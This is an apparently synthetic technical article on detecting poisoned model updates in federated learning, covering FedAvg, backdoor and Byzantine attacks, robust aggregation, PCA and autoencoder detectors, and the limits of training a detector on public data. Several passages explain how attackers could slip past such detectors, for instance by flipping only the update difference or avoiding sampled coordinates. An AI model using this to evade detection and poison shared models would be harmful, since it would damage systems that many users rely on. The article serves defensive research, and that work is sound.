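# Spectral anomaly detection of malicious model updates in federated learning, and its need for clean reference data

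## Federated learning and the problem of poisoned updates

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leave their owners. A central server holds the shared model, usually called the global model. The participants, or clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own private data and sends back only the result. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google proposed the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They designed it for mobile phones, whose photos and typed messages make good training data but are often too private to upload. Products that now use it include Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and WeBank's risk-prediction service for reinsurance, according to *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024).

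Because clients' data stays private, the server cannot see what a client trained on, or whether it trained at all. A malicious client can therefore send back an update that damages the global model or plants a hidden behaviour in it. One defence is spectral anomaly detection, in which the server compresses each update to a short list of numbers and rejects updates that do not fit the normal pattern. The server needs examples of normal updates to learn that pattern. The best-known version of the method gets them by training on a public dataset, which a federated deployment may well not have.

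### One round of federated averaging

The standard algorithm, federated averaging or FedAvg, runs in rounds. At the start of round *t* the server picks a random set of clients and sends each of them the current global model, a vector *w*<sub>t</sub> that contains every weight of the network. Client *k* then trains this model for a few passes over its own *n*<sub>k</sub> examples, using stochastic gradient descent, the usual procedure of many small corrective steps. It returns the new weights. The server averages whatever comes back, and a client with more examples counts for more:

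$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here *n* is the total number of examples that the selected clients hold. The average becomes the global model for the next round.

The vector that a client returns is its model update. It contains either the new weights or, in some systems, their difference from the old global model. The server can convert one into the other by adding or subtracting *w*<sub>t</sub>. Updates are long. The small convolutional network that McMahan and colleagues trained to read handwritten digits has 1,663,370 weights, so every client returned that many numbers in every round.

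In most of their digit experiments, the server drew 10 of the 100 clients each time. If ten such clients have equal amounts of data, nine honest ones might return changes to a single weight of 0.06, 0.07 and so on up to 0.14, which add up to 0.90. If the tenth client returns 0.10, the average is 0.10. If it returns −5, the average is (0.90 − 5)/10 = −0.41, and the weight moves in the wrong direction by about four times the intended step.

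An attacker who knows the other nine values can set the average exactly. To make the average equal *U*, it sends 10*U* − 0.90, so sending −10.9 produces an average of −1. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved the general case in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*: if the server combines updates using any fixed weighted sum that gives every client a nonzero weight, a single malicious client can force the result to be any vector. The proof assumes the attacker knows all the other updates, which a real client rarely would. But an attacker who only wants to do damage does not need that knowledge, because a large enough number outweighs the rest.

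### What attackers send

A poisoned update is one designed by its sender to harm the global model or plant a chosen behaviour in it. An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy. Much of the literature calls this a Byzantine attack, after the distributed computing term for a machine that may behave arbitrarily and send any message (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018, *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*). A backdoor attack changes the model's output only on inputs that the attacker chooses. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an image classifier that labels cars with a racing stripe as birds but classifies every other image correctly. A server that tests the global model on ordinary images would notice the drop in accuracy from an untargeted attack but could easily miss a backdoor.

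Experiments often use three simple attacks. In a sign-flipping attack, the client trains honestly and then reverses the sign of every number in its update. This leaves the update's length unchanged, so a defence that only checks for oversized vectors will miss it. In an additive noise attack, the client adds random Gaussian noise to its update. In a label-flipping attack, the client changes the labels on its training data, for instance by marking sevens as fives, and then trains as instructed.

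Label flipping corrupts the data so that ordinary training produces a malicious update, whereas the other two attacks alter the update directly. Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, call these data poisoning and model poisoning. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that attackers who controlled the update could plant a backdoor with far fewer clients than attackers who could only tamper with data. How long such a backdoor lasts is less clear. They reported that it can persist for many rounds after a single malicious submission, but *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) warns that one client's backdoor may fade as later rounds overwrite it. It also rates Bagdasaryan and colleagues' method of replacing the whole model as less realistic in practice.

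*Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López and colleagues, 2022) describes Sybil attacks, in which several attackers work together or one attacker simulates fictitious clients. Any defence that relies on most clients being honest is vulnerable to these attacks.

### Why honest updates disagree

Poisoned updates are hard to spot because honest updates usually differ from one another. Honest updates would look roughly alike if every client's data were a random sample from one common pool, a condition called independent and identically distributed (IID). Federated data are usually non-IID, meaning that the distribution differs from client to client. For example, the data on each person's phone reflect that person's habits.

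The common benchmark for federated learning on unevenly distributed data comes from McMahan and colleagues. They took the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, sorted them by digit, cut the sorted list into 200 shards of 300 images, and dealt two shards to each of 100 clients. Most clients therefore hold only two of the ten digits. McMahan and colleagues called the split pathological and used it to test how well FedAvg handles such data. FedAvg still worked, but much more slowly. With the same training settings, the convolutional network needed about 20 rounds to reach 99% accuracy when the images were shuffled among clients, and more than 200 on the two-digit split.

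A client that holds only threes and eights never sees a seven, so every training step lowers the model's tendency to answer "seven". A client with sevens pushes the same weights in the opposite direction. Both clients are honest, and their updates are correct for their own data. These opposing changes largely cancel when FedAvg averages them over many clients, which is why it works at all, but each individual update is a biased estimate of what training on everyone's data would give.

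Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, measured how differences between clients' data affect federated training. For each client, they summed the absolute differences between each class's share of the client's data and its share of the whole population. With ten equally common digits, this sum is 0 for a client with a representative sample, 1.6 for a client with two digits in equal parts, and 1.8 for a client with one. They proved that a larger sum loosens the bound on how far the federated model can drift from a centrally trained one, and in their experiments the drift did grow with the sum. Accuracy also fell, although no client was malicious. With one class per client, it fell by up to 11 percentage points on MNIST, 51 on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and 55 on a set of spoken keywords. With two classes per client, it fell by about 2 points on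 MNIST and between 12 and 16 on the others.

The natural divergence between honest updates can hide malicious ones. *GuardFed* (2025) makes this point about small, stealthy changes in particular.

### Limiting outliers or naming them

Defences fall into two families. Robust aggregation replaces the weighted average with a rule that limits how far a small group of clients can shift the result, without identifying which clients are malicious. Detection identifies suspect updates, removes them, and averages the rest as usual.

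Three robust rules appear in almost every comparison:

- **Krum**, from Blanchard and colleagues, scores each update by its summed squared distance to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours, where *n* is the number of updates and *f* the number of malicious clients the server allows for. It then adopts the single update with the lowest score and ignores the others.
- The **geometric median** is the point whose total distance to all the updates is smallest. As Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, note, it withstands arbitrary corruption so long as the corrupted clients hold less than half of the total weight.
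- The **trimmed mean** handles each coordinate separately: it drops a fixed fraction of the largest and smallest values and averages what remains. Yin and colleagues analysed it together with the coordinate-wise median.

For the ten clients above, all three methods give results close to the honest average of 0.10, even with the −5 included. A trimmed mean that drops one value from each end gives 0.095. The geometric median of single numbers is their ordinary median, which is also 0.095, and Krum (with *f* = 1) returns a value between 0.09 and 0.11.

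The honest clients in that example, however, agreed. Blanchard and colleagues' proof likewise assumes that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution, centred on the true gradient. Bagdasaryan and colleagues objected early on that such assumptions are plainly false in federated learning, and the objection has held up. In *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning*, Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues (2026) write that malicious clients can be treated as outliers when all clients have identically distributed data, but that when the data differ, removing outliers can make the model worse.

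Suppose seven clients return a change of 0 for some weight and three return a change of 1. If the three are malicious, the right answer is 0. If all ten are honest and those three are the only clients with any fours in their data, the right answer is the mean, 0.3, and using the median, 0, would discard what the model needed to learn about fours. Because the ten numbers are the same in both cases, no rule that uses only those numbers can get both right.

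Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) generalize this difficulty in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. They compare a rule's squared error, the squared distance between its output and the honest average, with the variance of the honest updates. For every aggregation rule, the worst-case ratio of error to variance is at least *f*/(*n* − 2*f*), where *f* of the *n* clients are malicious. This bound is 1/8 with one malicious client in ten and 2 with four in ten. An attacker can therefore cause a larger error when the honest clients disagree more, whatever the rule. The same work contains the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. MultiKrum is a variant of Krum that averages several of the best-scoring updates instead of adopting one, and practitioners tend to prefer it.

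Experiments on the two-digit split support some of this. In *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020) ran untargeted attacks with 30 or 50 malicious clients among the 100 selected in each round. Krum performed the same regardless of the type of attack or the number of attackers, because its main loss in performance came from building the global model on one client's biased update. The geometric median withstood additive noise but failed against sign-flipping. The runs with 50 attackers are a harsh test, because Krum's guarantee requires 2*f* + 2 < *n* and the geometric median's requires an honest majority, but Krum also lost performance with 30 attackers.

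If the server can detect which updates are poisoned, it can delete them and keep every honest update at full weight, including those from clients with unusual data. Krum and MultiKrum also discard updates, but they discard a preset number in every round, even when no one is attacking. A detector is supposed to remove an update only if that update looks poisoned. Li, Cheng and colleagues built their detector as a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each update and tries to rebuild it. They trained it on updates that the server had produced itself.

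Detection also has drawbacks. It needs to see individual updates, but many federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only their sum. Pillutla and colleagues showed how to approximate the geometric median from a few such sums, with about three times as much communication as plain averaging. A detector that must inspect each client's update has no equally simple workaround. Detection can also flag honest clients as malicious. In the *FLAegis* (2025) experiments, detection accuracy stayed close to 0.8 when no client was malicious, so roughly one honest client in five was wrongly flagged. On non-IID data, excluding such a client may deprive the model of its only examples of some class.

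A detector has to distinguish malicious updates from those that are unusual only because the client's data are unusual, and distance from the other clients' updates is not enough to tell them apart. The detector also needs a reference for what a normal update looks like, which is hard for the server to obtain because it sees neither the clients' data nor their training. The server could estimate this reference from the clients' own updates, but some of those may be poisoned. It could instead compute updates from a small trusted collection of data, called a root dataset, but those data may not resemble the clients' data closely enough.

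## Low-dimensional embeddings and what makes an update a spectral outlier

Krum identifies odd updates by measuring how far each one lies from the others. This works poorly for vectors with millions of coordinates, because the distances between them tend to be nearly equal. In *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues proved a general version of this effect for a fixed number of random data points and a query point. If the variance of the distances from the query point shrinks towards zero relative to their squared average as the number of dimensions grows, the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest tends to 1. In their simulations, the contrast between the nearest and farthest points could weaken with as few as 15 dimensions.

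Suppose that honest updates have a million coordinates and differ only by independent random noise, with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate. Any two of them then lie about √2,000,000 ≈ 1,414 apart, and this distance varies by only about 1 from pair to pair. Now suppose a malicious client shifts its update by 30 units, or 30 standard deviations, in a single direction. Its distance to an honest update rises only to √(2,000,000 + 900), an increase of about 0.3. This is smaller than the normal variation between pairs, so a distance test would not detect it. If the server kept just ten directions, including the one the attacker used, honest updates would lie about 4.5 apart and the malicious one about 30 away from them.

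That short list of ten numbers is an embedding, a vector that stands for a much longer one and keeps its main variation. It helps here because it drops coordinates that contain only noise. In *A survey on unsupervised outlier detection in high-dimensional numerical data*, Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012) criticize researchers for lumping several problems together as the "curse of dimensionality". They list irrelevant attributes hiding relevant ones as a separate problem from distances between points becoming similar. High dimension also affects robust aggregation. According to *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (2023), the statistical errors of Krum, the trimmed mean and similar rules grow with the number of model parameters.

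Whether ten directions can stand in for a million depends on how honest updates vary. Beyer and colleagues point out that their result fails for data on a straight line, because one number locates each point however many coordinates it has. In *Recycling Model Updates in Federated Learning*, Azam, Hosseinalipour and colleagues (2022) found that gradients, the vectors of corrections that training computes for the weights, also vary mostly along relatively few directions. They trained several image networks centrally, collected the gradients from successive passes over the data, and counted the directions needed to account for 95% or 99% of the variation. The count was often as low as a tenth of the number of gradients, or about ten directions for a hundred gradients.

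This is encouraging, but it concerns one central training run over time. A detector in federated learning has to compare many clients with different data within a round. Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *SpectralKrum*, expect the leading directions to capture the progress that clients share and most client-specific variation to fall outside them. If they are right, an honest client with unusual data will also stand out as unusual.

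### Projection and residual

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the leading directions from examples. The server starts with reference updates, which it trusts and uses to define what is normal. It subtracts their mean and computes their covariance matrix, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together. The eigenvectors of this matrix are perpendicular directions, and each one's eigenvalue is the variance of the updates along it. The server keeps the *r* eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and makes them the columns of a matrix *U*. These columns span the benign subspace, the few directions in which honest updates mostly vary.

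For a new update *d*, the product *U*<sup>T</sup>*d* is the embedding, a list of *r* numbers. Multiplying by *U* again gives *UU*<sup>T</sup>*d*, the point of the subspace closest to *d*. The part left over is the residual, and its length measures how far the update sticks out of the subspace:

$$\rho(d) = \lVert d - UU^{\top}d \rVert$$

A simple detector flags any update whose residual exceeds a threshold. Tripathi and colleagues, for example, set the threshold so that 98% of past updates fall below it.

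For example, if updates have three coordinates and the first two axes span the benign subspace, the projection keeps the first two coordinates and sets the third to zero. The residual is then the absolute value of the third coordinate.

| Update | Values | Embedding | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (2, 1, 0.1) | (2, 1) | 0.1 |
| Malicious, with a large third coordinate | (2, 1, 3) | (2, 1) | 3 |
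| Sign-flipped | (−2, −1, −0.1) | (−2, −1) | 0.1 |

The residual detects the update (2, 1, 3), whose embedding looks normal, but misses the sign-flipped update. Reversing *d* reverses both its projection and the remainder, so *ρ*(−*d*) always equals *ρ*(*d*). The residual also misses scaling inside the subspace. For example, (200, 100, 0) has a residual of zero, although it would dominate the average.

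If updates are measured from the mean of the honest updates, flipping increases the residual only when that mean lies partly outside the subspace. With a mean of (2, 1, 0), which lies in the subspace, the flipped update is at (−4, −2, −0.1) relative to the mean and still has a residual of 0.1. A detector therefore cannot rely on a linear residual to catch sign-flipping and must also score where the update lies within the subspace.

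One standard score for position divides the squared distance from the mean along each direction by the variance in that direction, then adds the results:

$$s(d) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

Here *y*<sub>i</sub> is the update's distance from the mean along direction *i*, and *λ*<sub>i</sub> is the eigenvalue. If honest updates have a standard deviation of 0.5 along both axes, the flipped update scores 16/0.25 + 4/0.25 = 80. If honest updates are also normally distributed, only one in a hundred would score above 9.2, so the flipped one stands out. But if the clients' data differ so much that the standard deviation is 4, the same flipped update scores 16/16 + 4/16 = 1.25, which is typical of an honest update.

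Scoring updates by their position therefore works less well the more honest updates differ from one another. Some attacks exploit this by staying within the normal range of honest updates, both inside the subspace and outside it. Tripathi and colleagues found that the residual gave no useful signal against one such attack or against label-flipping.

### Autoencoders as curved subspaces

PCA can only fit flat subspaces. An autoencoder is a neural network that can fit curved ones. Its first half, the encoder *f*, turns an update into a short embedding, and its second half, the decoder *g*, turns the embedding back into a full-length vector. The reconstruction error is the distance between an update and the version rebuilt from its embedding:

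$$e(d) = \lVert d - g(f(d)) \rVert$$

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise the reconstruction error on the reference updates, usually measured as squared error. Because the embedding is short, the network cannot simply copy its input and has to learn how the coordinates of normal updates depend on one another. An update that breaks those dependencies should therefore have a large reconstruction error. If the encoder and decoder are both linear, the best autoencoder finds the same subspace as PCA, and its reconstruction error is the PCA residual.

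A non-linear autoencoder can in principle catch the sign-flipped update. If it has learned to rebuild only updates near (2, 1, 0), it may turn (−2, −1, −0.1) into something close to (2, 1, 0), with an error of about 4.5 instead of 0.1. This is not guaranteed, because training constrains the network only near the reference updates, and elsewhere it may rebuild a harmful update quite accurately.

A variational autoencoder, the kind that Li and colleagues used, adds randomness to the embedding. For each update, the encoder outputs a probability distribution *q*(*z*|*d*), usually a normal distribution with its own mean and variance in each dimension. The network draws an embedding *z* from this distribution and passes it to the decoder. In a common form, training minimises

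$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z|d)}\lVert d - g(z)\rVert^2 + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|d)\,\Vert\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

The first term is the average squared reconstruction error. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution departs from a standard normal distribution, and *β* sets its weight. This penalty keeps the embeddings of normal updates close together near the origin and discourages the network from mapping each reference update to its own separate region.

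The penalty also grows with an embedding's distance from the origin. A detector that scores only reconstruction error does not use this distance after training, so it can flag a sign-flipped update only if the decoder reconstructs it poorly.

### What "spectral" means

The spectrum of a matrix is its set of eigenvalues, so PCA is literally a spectral method. The phrase "spectral anomaly detection" came to federated learning from a general survey, *Anomaly Detection* by Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009). The survey uses it for methods that approximate data using the combinations of attributes that capture most of its variability. These methods assume that normal and anomalous points look clearly different in some lower-dimensional subspace, and the survey lists dependence on this assumption as one of their disadvantages.

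Li and colleagues, who describe themselves as the first to apply the idea to federated learning, cite the survey by Chandola and colleagues and call their method spectral because it compares updates in a low-dimensional space. Their autoencoder computes no eigenvalues, so it is not spectral in the strict sense. Chandola and colleagues had placed neural networks scored by reconstruction error in the chapter on classification-based methods, not the one on spectral methods. In this literature, "spectral" has come to mean little more than "based on a low-dimensional embedding". The thesis *Spectral Methods for Outlier Detection in Machine Learning* uses a similarly broad definition.

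Two other kinds of defence are also called spectral. In signal processing, a spectrum shows how much of a signal lies at each frequency. In Licciardi, Leo and Carbone's (2026) *Wavelet Scattering Transform and Fourier Representation for Offline Detection of Malicious Clients*, each client summarises its data by Fourier or wavelet features, which describe patterns at different frequencies or scales. Blurring an image, for instance, weakens its high frequencies. A classifier on the server then uses these summaries, rather than model updates, to label clients as benign or malicious before federated training starts.

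Spectral clustering looks for groups among clients, whereas PCA looks for directions among the coordinates of their updates. It uses the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes similarities between clients. *FedCut* (Gu, Fan and colleagues, 2022) treats each update as a node in a graph and connects every pair with a weight that falls as the distance between them grows. It then normalises the matrix of weights and counts the eigenvalues close to 1, which gives the number of separate groups. If 70 honest clients form one tight group and 30 attackers all send unrelated updates far from it, 31 eigenvalues are close to 1. If the 30 attackers collude in two tight groups, there are three.

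### Outside the subspace or far along it

PCA-based detectors use the leading directions in two opposite ways. The residual test learns the subspace from trusted updates and flags updates that fall outside it. The main-direction test needs no trusted updates. It finds the direction in which the current batch, honest and malicious together, varies most, and flags the updates that lie farthest along it. The reasoning is that attackers who all push the same way will create a large variation of their own. Divide-and-conquer filtering, a well-known defence, uses the main-direction test.

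Suppose ten clients each send an update with two coordinates. Four honest clients send (1, 0), four other honest clients send (−1, 0), and two attackers send (0, 10). The mean is (0, 2). The variance is 0.8 along the first axis and 16 along the second, so the main direction is the second axis, the one the attackers chose. Along that axis, the honest updates lie 2 from the mean and the malicious ones 8, so the test correctly flags the two malicious updates.

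If the server instead treated this batch as trusted data and fitted a one-dimensional benign subspace to it, the subspace would run along the second axis through the mean. Both malicious updates would then have a residual of 0, and all eight honest updates a residual of 1. A detector that uses residuals therefore needs reference updates that are clean, or at least too lightly contaminated for the attackers' direction to be among the leading directions.

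The main-direction test avoids that requirement by assuming that attackers cause the largest variation in the batch. When the clients' data differ, honest clients may cause that variation and be flagged. The test can also fail if the attackers' updates do not share a common direction. In tests by Gu and colleagues on images of clothing, with data spread evenly among the clients, the performance of divide-and-conquer filtering fell by more than 10% under Gaussian noise, probably because each attacker's noise points in a different direction and a test along one direction cannot catch them all.

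### What compression throws away

An embedding preserves the directions with the most variation, which need not be the ones that matter most to the model. The idea that training takes place in a few directions goes back to *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari, 2018), which found that gradients soon come to lie mostly in the few directions in which the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, curves most steeply. Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) tested this directly in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* They trained small networks until about 95% of the gradient's length lay in these dominant directions. When they then projected every later step onto those directions, training stopped making progress. When they instead removed the dominant part, training continued as well as before, although they had discarded most of each step.

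Song and colleagues explain the result with a loss that has only two parameters, ½(1000*x*² + *y*²). At the point (0.01, 0.5) the gradient is (10, 0.5), almost entirely in the *x* direction, but nearly all the remaining distance to the minimum is along *y*. Random sampling of training examples keeps pushing the model slightly away from the minimum in the steep direction, and the corrections dominate the gradient. When they computed gradients on all the data at once, the alignment with the dominant directions disappeared. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) also found that training stalls when restricted to the dominant directions, though training without them from the start was often unstable at larger step sizes.

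These experiments show that directions that account for a large share of the variation can account for only a small share of the learning. They do not show how much a PCA of client updates would lose. The dominant directions in the experiments come from the curvature of the loss, whereas a client's update sums many steps, over which some of the back-and-forth noise should cancel. Still, a detector that compares only embeddings could discard the part of an update that changes the model's behaviour. The residual test retains the length of that part but not its direction, so a small harmful change can go undetected among ordinary differences of the same size.

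The subspace may also be partly noise. *No Subspace to Track* (2026) compares the leading gradient subspaces computed from two halves of one training batch, using a language model with 160 million parameters. The two subspaces were 64% to 71% of the maximum possible distance apart, although only the sample differed. Many of the directions can still agree, because most of this distance comes from a few that disagree completely. Each of these subspaces comes from a single gradient, whereas PCA computes one from a collection of updates, but a server with few reference updates faces the same risk. As it keeps more directions, the later ones may reflect the particular sample more than any lasting pattern.

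Some detectors lose information before they compute an embedding. Training an autoencoder with a million inputs takes a lot of computation, so Li and colleagues gave theirs a surrogate vector made of randomly sampled coordinates from the update. They chose random sampling because it is efficient, and acknowledged that it may not give the best representation.

For attacks that alter every coordinate, sampling loses little. If an attacker adds Gaussian noise to a million coordinates, a sample of 3,000 is enough to estimate the noise's total squared length to within about 3%. A change confined to a few coordinates is another matter. Each coordinate has a 0.3% chance of being in the sample, so the chance that the sample includes at least one of 100 altered coordinates is

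$$1 - (1 - 0.003)^{100} \approx 0.26$$

About three times in four, the sample includes no altered coordinate, so the surrogate vector is exactly what it would have been without the attack, and no detector can identify the attack from it. Even when the sample includes an altered coordinate, it is usually only one of 3,000 numbers. If the normal reconstruction errors are independent and normally distributed, that coordinate must change by about nine times its usual error to raise the total squared error by one standard deviation.

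Drawing a fresh sample every round would raise the chance of sampling part of the change to about 95% over ten rounds. A trained autoencoder cannot easily use fresh samples, because each of its inputs has to represent the same weight every time. With a fixed sample, a change that falls outside it in the first round stays outside it in every later round, and an attacker who learned which coordinates the server had sampled could avoid them. The server could instead use random projection, making each of the 3,000 numbers a random weighted sum of all the coordinates. Every change would then affect the result, but a straightforward implementation needs three billion multiplications per update.

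Another shortcut is to inspect a single layer, often the last. In the digit-reading network of McMahan and colleagues, the last layer contains 5,130 weights, about 0.3% of the total. This layer is a sensible place to check for label-flipping because each digit has its own set of weights there, and relabelling sevens as fives pushes those two sets in opposite directions. But a detector that inspects only the last layer cannot catch an attacker who alters only earlier layers and leaves the last as honest training would have made it.

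## The detector trained on centrally produced updates

A group from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and the Chinese bank WeBank developed the best-known spectral detector over two papers. In *Abnormal Client Behavior Detection in Federated Learning*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2019) trained an autoencoder on updates that had accumulated at the server in earlier rounds. Four months later, Li and colleagues published the version that trains on updates the server makes itself from public data.

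### Scoring clients in the 2019 version

In the 2019 detector, the server takes 3,000 weights at random from the network's last convolutional layer and uses them as the surrogate vector for each update. In the network that Li and colleagues tested, this layer connects 32 input channels to 32 output channels through 3 × 3 filters, so it has 9,216 weights. The surrogate vector therefore contains about a third of the layer's weights and less than half a percent of the whole network's.

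The autoencoder has four hidden layers of 64, 32, 32 and 64 units. With 3,000 inputs, its first layer has 192,000 connections, whereas with a million inputs it would have 64 million.

The autoencoder trains on updates that the server has collected from real clients before detection begins, so the training data show how honest updates vary with the clients' data. But the method does not check that these early updates are honest, so an attacker who had taken part from the start would influence what the autoencoder learns as normal.

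Once trained, the autoencoder gives each client *k* a squared reconstruction error *e*<sub>k</sub>. The server converts this into an anomaly score by comparing it with the smallest error of the round:

$$A_k = \frac{1 + e_k}{1 + \min_j e_j}$$

The client with the smallest error scores exactly 1, and all others score higher. In the average, the server then replaces the client's usual weight, *n*<sub>k</sub>/*n*, with a credit score:

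$$\alpha_k = \frac{n_k\, A_k^{-L}}{\sum_j n_j\, A_j^{-L}}$$

The constant *L* determines how sharply the credit falls as the anomaly score rises. Li and colleagues set it to 2 and recommend a larger value when one client owns a large share of the data.

Suppose 20 clients have equal amounts of data, and 14 honest ones each have an error of 0.5 while six malicious ones each have an error of 5. The anomaly scores are 1 for the honest clients and 6/1.5 = 4 for the malicious ones, so each malicious client gets a sixteenth of an honest client's credit. Together, the malicious clients have 2.6% of the total weight, compared with 30% under FedAvg.

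This result depends on the scale of the errors because of the 1s in the anomaly score. Li and colleagues call *e*<sub>k</sub> a mean squared error, but their formula adds up the squares without dividing by 3,000. If the server divided by 3,000, the two errors in the example would be about 0.00017 and 0.0017. Every anomaly score would then be close to 1, and the malicious clients would keep 29.9% of the weight.

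The credit score never falls to zero, but it limits the influence of very large updates. If the autoencoder cannot reconstruct an update of length *R*, the squared error grows roughly as *R*². With *L* = 2, the credit shrinks as 1/*R*⁴, so the update's effect on the average, which is its credit times its length, shrinks as 1/*R*³. This works only if the surrogate contains some of the enlarged weights.

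The server can also exclude suspected clients by giving zero weight to any client whose anomaly score exceeds a threshold. Li and colleagues suggest using the mean or the median of the round's scores as the threshold, and they used the mean in their experiments. A median threshold would remove about half of the clients in every round, whether or not anyone was attacking.

They tested both variants on FEMNIST, a collection of 801,074 handwritten characters in 62 classes from 3,500 writers. Each writer acted as one client. The data were non-IID without artificial sorting because people write differently and contributed different numbers of samples. The server selected 20 writers per round, six of whom (30%) were malicious. The attackers flipped signs, added noise, or used gradient ascent, which trains the model to increase its errors.

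Both variants gave a more accurate global model than Krum, the geometric median and the trimmed mean under all three attacks. Removing suspects brought accuracy almost to the level of FedAvg without attackers. Under sign-flipping, the detector beat the geometric median, the best of the three robust rules, by 10% or more.

The sign-flipping result is less impressive than it looks, because the attackers flipped the signs of the weights themselves rather than of their difference from the global model. Suppose the global model's weights have a norm of 10 and local training moves them by at most 0.5. A flipped update then lies about 20 from the global model. Flipping only the difference would keep the malicious update within 0.5 of the global model, as honest updates are, and make it much harder to detect.

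### Central training on public data

The 2020 method works as follows:

1. The server trains a model of the same design as the global model on a public dataset, without involving any clients. It saves the weights after every training step.
2. It samples coordinates from each saved vector to make a surrogate.
3. It trains a variational autoencoder to rebuild these surrogates. The encoder and decoder each have two hidden layers of 500 units, and the embedding has 100 numbers.
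4. In each federated round, it samples the same coordinates from every client's update and computes the reconstruction error.
5. It averages these errors and discards every update whose error is above the average.
6. It combines the remaining updates with FedAvg.

The main change from 2019 is that the server now produces the reference updates, so an attacker can corrupt them only by corrupting the public dataset. In 2019 they came from clients, any of whom might have been malicious. Li and colleagues also give a theorem about the harm an update can do, as a reason to expect harmful updates to look abnormal.

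To train the detector this way, the server needs a public dataset that suits the task, a requirement that later work has criticised. The centrally produced updates also don't show how honest clients differ from one another. Central training draws on the whole dataset at every step, so the autoencoder is never trained on updates like those from a client that has only the digits 3 and 8.

Saving the weights at every step produces plenty of vectors. If the server trained on 10,000 images in batches of 32, one pass would take 313 steps, and ten passes would give about 3,130 reference updates. But neighbouring vectors differ by only one small step, and they follow a single path from an untrained model to a trained one, whereas the updates in a federated round all start from the same model and move in many directions.

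The detector therefore depends on the federated model following a training path similar to the centrally trained model's. Starting both models from the same initial weights should help, because the detector compares individual weights, and two networks that start from different random weights can become equally accurate with different weights.

The server does little extra work during federated training because it trains the detector in advance. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis*, timed the method alongside their own detector on five datasets. Preparing the autoencoder took 400 to 4,528 seconds, and checking the updates then took less than a tenth of a second per round. Their own detector needed no preparation but took 2 to 9 seconds.

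### The 2020 experiments

Li and colleagues tested the method on three datasets, covering image classification and sentiment analysis. Of the 100 clients, 30 or 50 were malicious in the untargeted attacks, and 20 or 30 in the backdoor attacks.

The detector is less prone to the problems Krum and the geometric median had in these experiments. It averages many updates, so no single client's data dominate, and it removes flipped updates before they can shift the average. With the detector, the global model withstood untargeted and backdoor attacks.

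Li and colleagues also measured how well the detector identified the malicious clients, using the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

*TP* is the number of malicious clients the detector flags, *FP* the number of honest clients it flags, and *FN* the number of malicious clients it misses. A perfect detector scores 1. A detector that flags every client scores 0.67 when 50 of 100 clients are malicious and 0.46 when 30 are.

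The F1 scores ranged from 0.97 to 1.00 for untargeted attacks and from 0.87 to 1.00 for backdoors. With 30 attackers, a score of 0.87 could mean either that the detector caught all of them but removed nine honest clients, or that it missed seven attackers and removed no honest clients. Missing seven attackers is much worse, because a few clients may be enough to plant a backdoor.

These scores come from favourable conditions. For the public dataset, Li and colleagues used the test split of the same dataset that they had divided among the clients. The training and test splits of a benchmark dataset usually have the same classes, the same format and a similar mix of examples, so this choice ensured that the reference updates matched the clients' task.

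The scores show that the detector can separate these attacks from honest updates when its reference data are close to ideal. A real server would have to find its public data elsewhere. A bank trying to detect poisoned fraud models, for example, might find only transactions from another country or from years ago. The scores do not measure how well the detector would work with such data, or how different the public data could be before it started to flag honest clients.

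The F1 score is also uninformative for rounds without an attack. With no malicious clients, *TP* is zero, so the score is 0 whether the detector flags one client or fifty, and undefined if it flags none. False alarms in these rounds depend largely on the threshold.

### The mean error as a threshold

Because the threshold is the mean error, the server does not have to choose a cut-off in advance. It also does not need to know the number of attackers, which Krum requires. The threshold adjusts if all errors rise or fall together during training.

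Using the mean error as the threshold works well when many attackers have similar, large errors. Suppose 70 honest clients each have an error of 1 and 30 malicious clients each have an error of 10. The mean is (70 + 300)/100 = 3.7, which separates the two groups perfectly.

If all 100 clients are honest and their errors are spread symmetrically around 1, the mean is 1 and about half of the clients are above it. The server therefore removes about 50 honest clients. Unless all the errors are identical, it always removes at least one client, because the largest error is above the mean.

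More generally, let *h* be the average error of the honest clients, *m* the average error of the malicious ones, and *p* the malicious share of all clients. The threshold is then

$$(1-p)\,h + p\,m = h + p\,(m-h)$$

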